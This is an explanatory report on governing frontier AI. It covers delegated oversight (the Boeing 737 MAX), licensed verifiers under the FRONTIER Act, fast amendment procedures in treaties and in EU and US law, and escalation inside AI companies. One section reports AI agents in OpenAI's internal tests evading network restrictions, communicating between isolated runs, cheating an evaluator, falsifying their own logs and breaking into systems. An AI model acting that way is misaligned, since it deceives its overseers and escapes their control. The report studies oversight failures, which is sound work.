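An appeal takes a decision to a second body, often a court, without waiting for the delegating body to notice a mistake. Appeals tend to correct more false alarms than missed dangers unless outsiders can also challenge approvals. A company that is refused permission knows it has lost and can pay lawyers, while members of the public seldom know that an approval has exposed them to danger.

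Reports, vetoes, threats of dismissal and requirements to give reasons all fail when the large body cannot judge the technical evidence. They all depend on that judgment, so adding more of them helps little. Fixed limits and expiry dates still work, and so does hiring a second group of experts to repeat some of the smaller body's checks.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had most of these powers over Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing employees checked on the agency's behalf that the company's designs met federal rules. The FAA could keep any part of the work. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

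The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could activate it. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

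On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS, part of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots of an existing procedure for such failures. In December, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 on board.

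The FAA commissioned a review by a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In October 2019 the panel reported that delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely enough involved. But it found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Separate groups had each received only some of the information about the software, and nobody at the agency had put it all together. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA.

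In September 2020, a US House committee went further, blaming faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees in this role who answered said they had at times perceived undue pressure. Indonesia's investigators blamed MCAS too, but they also found mistakes in the airline's maintenance and the crew's response.

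Boeing's representatives thus had real authority over much of the certification, while the FAA kept formal authority. The agency had required reports, but the crucial information did not reach the officials who needed it, and the strongest outside warning was a crash. The agency's veto was of little use because those officials did not know about the danger.

Regulators that had delegated nothing to Boeing acted sooner after the second accident:

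| Date in March 2019 | Authorities that grounded or banned the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, the United Kingdom, the European Union's aviation agency and India, among others |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States |

On 12 March the FAA still said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It changed its position the next day, citing evidence from the wreckage and satellite data showing that the two flights had followed similar paths. Some of the earlier groundings were based on little more than two crashes of new aircraft of the same type within five months. The regulators behind them had a good reason to act on weak evidence, because they could lift a grounding within days if they were wrong, though the FAA's defenders could say that they had guessed and happened to be right. Grounding the aircraft was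 also costly for China, whose airlines flew nearly a hundred of them.

The FAA did not let the MAX carry passengers again until November 2020. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but restricted it. Among other changes, the FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it. It must also validate a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating certain work on critical systems.

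### Licensed private regulators

Governments have even fewer specialists in frontier AI than the FAA had in aircraft software. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a different kind of delegate, private regulators that compete for business under government licence. Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such regulators would oversee.

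In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators develop ways of achieving it and apply for licences. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government audits their results and can suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that misses the target, which should keep them from competing on leniency. Hadfield and Clark argue that this keeps the political choice with elected governments while giving private firms a reason to invest in better testing methods.

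The idea depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. For self-driving cars, it can count accidents. Catastrophes caused by frontier models should be rare even under poor supervision, so a clean record is weak evidence of good supervision. If a careless regulator left a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careful one left 0.1%, the careless one would still have about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years. Hadfield and Clark would have government-appointed experts judge the regulators' methods for dealing with the use of models to make biological weapons. This could work, but the government would need some of the expertise it was trying to obtain from the market.

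The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, adopts part of this model. It would apply to developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an independent verifier, an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, to check its safety work. The verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, the benchmark described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. This standard is hard to apply because a verifier must compare benefits such as faster medical research with a small chance of mass death.

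Verifiers would report at least every six months, sending each report to the department and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not soften the findings before officials saw them. If new evidence undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to report it, and the developer would then have 21 days to respond to the department. The verifier could not stop anything itself, but it would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order.

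Some states have considered similar measures. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets officials approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme. A California bill to protect certified developers from some lawsuits failed.

### Who pays the verifier?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this rewards leniency, and compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop around for the agency that would give them the best rating. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, about a New York law on frontier AI, similarly objects that a developer has leverage over an assessor's findings because it decides whether to rehire the assessor.

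Supporters reply that verifiers would still be more independent than developers that check themselves. An argument for the bill in Fortune (2026) notes that Boeing does not decide alone whether a new aircraft may fly. For much of the 737 MAX, however, the FAA relied on decisions by Boeing's own employees, whereas verifiers would at least work for a separate organisation. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, also says in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that verification goes beyond auditing whether a developer kept its own promises, and compares it to an independent crash test.

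The bill has several protections against lenient verifiers. The Commerce Department could order further assessments to check a verifier's findings. It would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Verifiers would also have to disclose their funding. But the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This may persuade more organisations to apply for a licence, but it removes one of the main reasons to be careful.

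The bill is oddly stricter about conflicts of interest in a less important check, a separate annual audit of whether developers follow their own safety policies. It forbids developers to make the auditor's payment depend on the result, but leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Commerce Department.

AI Frontiers argues instead for requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that a private insurer would assess the risk and lose money if it underestimated it. This gives the insurer a strong reason to look closely at ordinary accidents. The incentive is weaker for the largest disasters, because an insurer cannot lose more than it owns or the policy covers.

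A simpler change would be to let developers pay their verifiers but not choose them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a study, published in 2013, of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The effect might be smaller for AI, because a second team can check a smoke measurement more easily than an assessment of a model's danger. But the Commerce Department could do the same by collecting fees from the developers and assigning the verifiers itself.

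Random assignment and a believable threat to revoke a verifier's licence would both require several competent verifiers. With only one or two available, revocation could leave a developer with nobody to check it, so officials would hesitate to revoke. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on how many verifiers there are, how much work they can take on and how independent they are of the AI industry.

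## How can rules that many parties agreed on be changed quickly?

Limits on a regulator or a developer work only while they fit the technology. Laws on frontier AI usually set thresholds by training computation, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. Suppose the computation needed halves every year. In three years, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with an eighth of the computation, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover the new model.

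The parties could negotiate a new threshold, but that might take as long as negotiating the old one. Diplomats working on shipping, aviation and the ozone layer therefore wrote quicker amendment procedures into their treaties. American agencies can instead change a rule at once and ask for comments afterwards.

### Shipping: silence counts as consent

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets safety rules for merchant ships, including rules on lifeboats and fire protection. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, administers it. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted amendments in six different years between 1966 and 1973, but none ever received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

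The 1974 version reversed the default for most of the technical rules. Article VIII, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reprints, sets out the steps of tacit acceptance:

1. A government proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. The committee, in which every party to the convention may take part, adopts the amendment by two-thirds of those present and voting. At least a third of the parties must be present.
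3. The IMO sends the text to all the parties, who have two years to object. The committee can choose a different period, but not less than one year.
4. The parties are taken to have accepted the amendment at the deadline unless more than a third of them have objected, or objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
5. The amendment takes effect six months later.

The shortest possible wait after adoption is therefore about 18 months, and the IMO gives 18 to 24 months as the usual range. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules were in force by July 2004.

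Under tacit acceptance, a government that is slow to reply no longer holds up an amendment. Suppose the convention has 168 parties, roughly the present number, and each has an even chance of sending a formal reply within two years. If all of them favoured an amendment, about 84 would accept it in that time, well short of the 112 needed under the old rule. Under the new rule, 57 objections block an amendment, so about 114 governments would have to oppose it before one could expect that many objections. The committee's vote is an earlier check, but 38 parties could adopt an amendment for everyone if only the minimum of 56 attended.

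A government that objects in time is not bound, even if the amendment passes. But other countries may refuse to recognise its ships' safety certificates on the subject of the amendment, which could cause trouble in foreign ports. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year and keep that recognition.

The tonnage rule gives extra influence to countries with large ship registries. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's fleet by tonnage. With one or two other large registries, they could block an amendment that every other country wanted.

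The IMO's members kept the slow procedure for the SOLAS convention's main articles and the first chapter of its annex, where amendments still need acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. In the 2010s the committee decided to bring most SOLAS amendments into force together every four years, so that shipbuilders and inspectors would not face constant revisions.

### The ozone layer: adjustments and amendments

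The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification. To add a new chemical or a new kind of duty, they need an "amendment", which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol base adjustments on regular scientific assessments. The treaty text in Pick-upau's *Montreal Protocol* requires a proposal to reach the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and requires them to try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The decision normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of it.

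The original protocol required countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In London in 1990, the parties used an adjustment to turn this into a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. Each of these meetings also adopted an amendment, as did a 1997 meeting in Montreal, so it is possible to compare the two procedures directly:

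| Meeting | Adjustments took effect | Amendment took effect |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 (8 months) | August 1992 (25 months) |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 (10 months) | June 1994 (19 months) |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 (9 months) | November 1999 (26 months) |

The table understates the difference, because an amendment at first applies only to the countries that have ratified it. Verdragenbank's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists Angola as joining the London amendment only in June 2011, 21 years after the meeting. Adding a new group of chemicals can also take years of negotiation before ratification begins. The parties negotiated for seven years before they agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete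 the Ozone Layer*, and the amendment took effect in January 2019.

A country outvoted on an adjustment can avoid it only by leaving the protocol, which restricts trade with countries outside it. Governments could accept this because they had already agreed to control the chemicals and were giving up only their veto over the pace. An AI treaty could similarly let the parties change some rules, for example a computation threshold, by a vote that binds everyone, but require ratification to restrict a kind of system that the treaty did not yet cover. The negotiators would have to predict correctly which parts would need frequent changes.

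### Aviation: a common standard with declared exceptions

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another United Nations agency, sets standards for 193 countries on subjects from pilot licences to runway lights. Its elected council of a few dozen states adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the standard takes effect three months after the council sends it out, or later if the council chooses, unless a majority of all member states disapprove.

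A country that cannot or will not follow the standard may keep its own rule, but it must notify ICAO of the difference, within 60 days of adoption if the standard changes an existing one. ICAO then tells the other members. Nobody has to approve the exception, so one reluctant country cannot delay the rest, and pilots and airlines can learn from the notice that practice differs there. Other countries need not recognise certificates issued under requirements below the international minimum. Over the high seas, where no country has its own airspace, ICAO's rules of the air apply without exceptions.

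A typical ICAO standard takes about two years from first review to application, and most of that time goes into technical work and consultation before the council votes. ICAO can act much faster where the council has kept control of the details. On 22 February 2016, the council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, effective 1 April, by changing its technical instructions on dangerous goods without amending the convention's annexes.

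The system depends on countries declaring their differences, and some do not. An undeclared difference is worse than a declared one because other countries keep trusting a certificate they might otherwise have questioned. Exceptions would also be riskier in rules for frontier models than in most aircraft rules. A country can turn away an aircraft that fails its standards, but it cannot easily keep out a model whose weights a developer has published in a country with a declared exception.

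### The United States: act first and consult afterwards

A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, answers the important ones and publishes the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Administrative Procedure Act lets the agency skip the proposal if it has "good cause" to find that the usual steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It can then issue an interim final rule, which is binding while the agency collects comments and considers changes.

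Agencies often use this exception. In December 2012, the Government Accountability Office reported that agencies had skipped the proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules published from 2003 to 2010. Major rules are mostly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. The office examined 123 major rules issued without a proposal, and agencies had cited good cause for 77% of them. Agencies asked for comments on 77 of the 123 rules but did not respond to the comments on 26 of those. When they did respond, they often improved the rule, so the lack of a response probably left some avoidable mistakes in force.

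The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, used an interim final rule in November 2026 to restrict remote access to AI chips. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power this way, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS released the new rule for inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

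Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served such customers must have a licence by 17 February, 90 days after the rule took effect. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will have about four weeks between the end of the comment period and that deadline to correct any mistakes.

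BIS had a good reason to act without warning, since a long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to rent more chips before the restriction began. But it did not have to prove this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual notice-and-comment requirement and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court, so the companies affected have fewer protections than the phrase "interim final rule" suggests. Morrison Foerster also points out that the rule contains contestable claims about the legality of data centre arrangements made before the rule existed.

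It is also unclear who will consider the comments. Companies will send their objections to BIS, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen such a rule that BIS had not written itself.

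Interim rules on chips have lasted for very different lengths of time. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that a licence requirement from November 2023 was still in force in May 2026. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights, in January 2025, but told its officials on 13 May not to enforce it, two days before companies had to comply. Although BIS can make a rule in three days, it did not formally remove this one until November 2026, and for those 18 months companies were unsure which parts of it still mattered.

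### Rules on AI that expect to change

Some parts of the EU's AI Act, like some parts of the Montreal Protocol, are easier to change than others. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, gave the European Commission power to change some of the Act through "delegated acts". For example, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as safety testing and incident reporting. The Commission can use delegated acts to raise or lower this threshold and to add other measures of capability.

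Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states and usually asks the public for comments over four weeks. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the act becomes law. This is also tacit acceptance, except that either institution can block the change alone. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal.

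The Commission can act more quickly on a single surprising model. It can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, and in serious cases it can restrict or recall a model. It can also issue guidelines without asking Parliament or the Council. Its July 2025 guidelines suggest 10²³ operations as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. Companies have good reason to follow such guidelines unless a court disagrees with them.

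"Implementing acts" add uniform rules for applying a law without changing the law itself. For most, a committee of member-state officials votes on the Commission's draft and can block it with a large enough majority. Parliament has no veto at this stage. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use an implementing act to approve a code of practice for general-purpose models and give it general validity across the EU.

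The code explains in detail how developers can meet their duties, including how to assess and reduce severe risks. Independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. They finished more than two months after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began to apply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused and must show by other means that it meets the duties. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, which is quick for a law but slow given how fast frontier models change.

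California's legislature kept more control. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year and recommend changes. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. A two-thirds vote in each house could make a change effective immediately. The yearly review makes legislators less likely to forget the definitions, but it doesn't require them to act.

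The FRONTIER Act, the US House bill on independent verifiers, would let a new under secretary of commerce raise its thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by rule, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Higher thresholds would cover fewer developers, and lowering them to cover more would take an act of Congress. The bill's basic tier starts at 10²⁶ operations and has no minimum revenue, so a small company with a very large model would have some duties.

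This restriction stops an official from extending the office's own power over companies that Congress never meant to regulate, while still letting the official release developers whose models have become ordinary. But if developers can build equally dangerous models with less computation each year, the threshold will need to come down, and the official would have to wait for Congress to lower it. For models capable of causing a catastrophe, a rule that covers too little is a more serious mistake than one that covers too much.

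### The EU's digital omnibus

The European Commission had no delegated power to change the AI Act's main timetable, so changing it required the same legislative procedure as the original law. Most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, were to begin on 2 August 2026. By 2025 it was clear that the technical standards for meeting these duties and many national authorities would not be ready in time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives these delays as a reason for changing the Act, because they made compliance more burdensome than expected.

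| Date | Step in the digital omnibus on AI |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the changes |
| Late April 2026 | Negotiators miss the expected date for a deal |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the agreed text |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes it |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The high-risk duties would have begun |

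Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the negotiators missed the April date because they disagreed about the list of products covered by both EU safety law and the Act. The process took about eight months, compared with forty for the original Act, and finished with six days to spare. Until then, companies had to prepare for duties that would probably not apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months.

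The Commission had wanted the duties to start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final date in case it never did. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. A flexible start might have matched the progress of the standards better, but it would have left companies unsure when the duties would begin and let the Commission control when an important part of the law took effect. Fixed dates kept that decision with legislators, at the risk that they would have to make it again.

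The omnibus also shows why some changes should go through the full procedure. Lawmakers used it to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. This required a political judgment rather than a technical update, because they had to weigh protecting victims against freedom of expression and legitimate uses such as medical images. They also gave the Commission new delegated powers, including one to limit duplicate requirements where other product-safety laws already give equal protection. The Commission may not use that power to reduce the AI Act's level of protection.

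### Speed, consent and exit

The procedures differ most in who can stop a change and whether someone who disagrees can stay outside it.

| Procedure | Time to take effect | Who can block the change | Way out for those who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | Usually 18–24 months after adoption | More than a third of parties, or parties with half the tonnage | A state can object and not be bound |
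| Montreal Protocol adjustment | About 8–10 months after adoption | More than a third of those voting, or a majority of either developing or developed countries voting | Leave the treaty |
| ICAO standard | Three months or more after adoption | A majority of member states | A state can declare a difference |
| US interim final rule | Immediately on publication | Congress and sometimes the courts | None for those covered |
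| EU delegated act | Three to six months after adoption | Parliament or the Council | None for those covered |
| Digital omnibus | Eight months after proposal | Parliament or the Council | None for those covered |

These periods start at different points, so they cannot be ranked exactly. A delegated act or an aviation standard may take many months to draft before the period counted here begins. The gap between a delegated act and the omnibus is smaller than one might expect, but lawmakers had an unusually strong reason to hurry the omnibus and cannot hurry every change to a threshold.

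The treaty procedures are fast enough to keep a safety standard or a threshold from becoming useless over several years, but none is fast enough for a model that becomes dangerous this month. A country's right to opt out of a change makes its consent easier to get, but that right is a bigger drawback in AI than in shipping. A ship has to enter foreign ports, where inspectors can check it, while a developer can train a model in one country and offer it almost everywhere over the internet.

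Democratic control is weakest for the American interim rule. The European Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act by voting against it. The US Congress lacks this power because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who can veto it.

### Who gains from fast updating?

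Critics object that quick procedures move power from elected legislatures to officials and large companies. Most members of a parliament will never read an amendment to a shipping annex or a delegated act on computation thresholds, and a three-month deadline can pass before they know why the change matters. Small countries have few specialists, so their silence may mean only that nobody had time to study the text, while a large developer can pay people to follow every draft. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had access to special workshops during the drafting of the EU code while civil society groups had fewer chances to take part.

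Supporters of faster procedures can reply that slow ones also favour officials and large firms. When an amendment to the 1960 shipping convention failed because too few governments replied, the old safety rules stayed in force, although governments had voted to change them. An outdated AI threshold benefits any developer that falls outside it. Companies can also get what they want through a full legislative vote. The omnibus went through Parliament and the Council, and many businesses got the delay they had asked for.

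The reply is convincing for numbers and technical lists whose purpose a legislature has already settled. It is much weaker for new bans or decisions about who must obey the law, because voters should be able to hold someone responsible for those choices. Thresholds are a hard case because they are numbers that also decide who must obey. One compromise would let the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act lower a threshold for a year, after which the change would lapse unless Congress had passed a law to keep it. The rules would then quickly cover a newly dangerous class of models, and an official who had gone too far would lose the extra power without anyone having to win a vote to remove it.

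Interim rules could have a similar limit, lapsing after a year unless the agency had published its answers to the comments. The agency could still act within days, and it would have a strong reason to read the comments. Agencies had no such reason for the 26 major rules in the Government Accountability Office's sample. The agency might answer carelessly to meet the deadline, but a court could examine its answers if Congress allowed companies to challenge them.

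## Who inside an AI company can stop a system, and do warnings reach them?

Officials can update a threshold only after somebody notices that a model has outgrown it. The first people to notice usually work for the developer, and few of them have the authority to act. An engineer's warning has to reach an executive who can stop the system, and that executive has to understand the warning and be willing to act on it.

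### What the companies have written down

The table sets out the arrangements that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee | Launch Review forum |
| Who advises | Internal experts and, usually, trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | No named body in version 3.0 of the framework |
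| Who can overrule | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case rests largely on the risk from competitors | Board | No named body in version 3.0 of the framework |
| What happens in an incident | Staff can report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish | Response teams investigate and contain it | Little detail in version 3.0 of the framework |

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils. Version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function", as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Google's engineers may know whom to call, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

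OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a release, running further tests or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leaders can also decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions and can demand reports, but it has to know that something is wrong before it can ask the right question. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This may bring safety specialists closer to the people building the models, but it may also leave nobody responsible for a pattern that appears only when someone combines several groups' observations.

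Anthropic has published the most about how staff can object. Its July 2026 policy lets employees report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The second option matters because the officer also approves releases. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member, and the board gets a quarterly summary of all reports. Anthropic promises to protect people who report breaches. At least 200 employees see its risk reports without redactions. But the channel is for breaches of the policy, and a model can be dangerous even if everybody has followed the policy.

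According to GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the current version, Anthropic promises a delay only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. In other cases no rule requires a pause, so an employee who thinks the safeguards are too weak has to persuade the executives that pausing is wise.

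OpenAI has an internal incident response plan. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. In its public account of the plan, OpenAI doesn't name an official who must be told of a serious event or set a time limit for telling one. Governments have set legal deadlines for reporting some incidents to them, but these do little good if the engineer who saw the first sign never passed it on.

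### Better marks for deciding than for escalating

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Companies did best on protocols for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50%, and six, including Anthropic and OpenAI, scored 75%. Scores for escalation, which mostly reflect plans for responding to incidents, were more uneven. Nvidia scored 75% because it promised regular safety drills, and Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored 50%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less. Meta and Microsoft had scored 75% for their decision protocols, so they had described how executives would decide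 but said almost nothing about how executives would learn of an emergency.

These scores rate what companies publish, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes. They also acknowledge that a company far from the frontier can easily make ambitious promises. Some of the scores are out of date. All twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but Anthropic has since agreed that external reviewers of its risk reports may publish anything except confidential information. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median score is 20%, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting what others already do.

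### From May to July 2026

A brief published on 21 September by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, describes the incident that led OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, falsified their own activity logs, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, all without a human directing the individual steps.

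Engineers first saw the unauthorised traffic in May, but the warning stayed inside the company, which had full access to the evidence, until the July audit. On this account, the engineers had not understood what they were seeing, which is a different failure from a manager ignoring a clear warning. Giving every employee a stop button would have helped only if someone had been willing to press it over some odd network traffic. A rule that staff must escalate any unexplained outside connection, however minor it looked, would probably have helped more. The FAA had a similar problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, when separate groups each knew something about the flight-control software but nobody combined what they knew.

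The falsified logs made the engineers' task harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a separate monitoring system to record what an agent does, so that the agent cannot edit the log. The UN panel concluded that OpenAI's success in stopping this incident offers no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

A warning sign can be less likely to reach a company's leaders when more people see it. As an invented example, suppose an engineer who alone sees something strange will report it with probability 0.8. If ten engineers see it and each assumes a colleague will deal with it, the probability for each might fall to 0.1. The chance that at least one reports it is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Making one person responsible for a warning can help prevent this.

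### A name on every decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply this idea to every important decision about a frontier model. They want an individual, rather than a committee or a job title, who can be asked afterwards why the decision was made. The rule would also cover smaller decisions leading up to a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to classify as minor. Under it, a specific person would have had to take responsibility for judging the traffic in May unimportant.

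The company's written record of each decision would also show who supplied the evidence and whether the decision was still reversible. Staff would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary. Anyone who overrode a warning would be named, while the names of those who objected would stay confidential. Each AI agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date.

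Naming a responsible person is of limited use if that person doesn't know what to do. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) examined whether the rules at five universities in Western Australia would lead to a decision in unfamiliar cases. It checked 133 public documents against 15 scenarios in which AI systems acted with increasing independence, from helping a student draft an assignment to representing a student in an appeal. In 55 of the 75 combinations of university and scenario, the documents gave no definite answer.

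| Role of the AI system | Cases with a clear route to a decision | Cases without one |
|---|---|---|
| Assists a person | 16 | 9 |
| Carries out a delegated task | 4 | 21 |
| Acts with standing authority | 0 | 25 |

In 50 of the 55 unresolved cases, the documents named a responsible role, but only in general terms, without adequate criteria or a process for deciding. Poudyal coded every case alone, using strict rules under which one missing element could leave a case unresolved. University staff might also manage well by calling a colleague, so the result is better evidence about the documents than about what would happen in a real case. But an AI company could easily have the same gap, where an engineer may know who the safety lead is but not whether a strange log entry is worth a call at night.

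### Evaluators and supervisors

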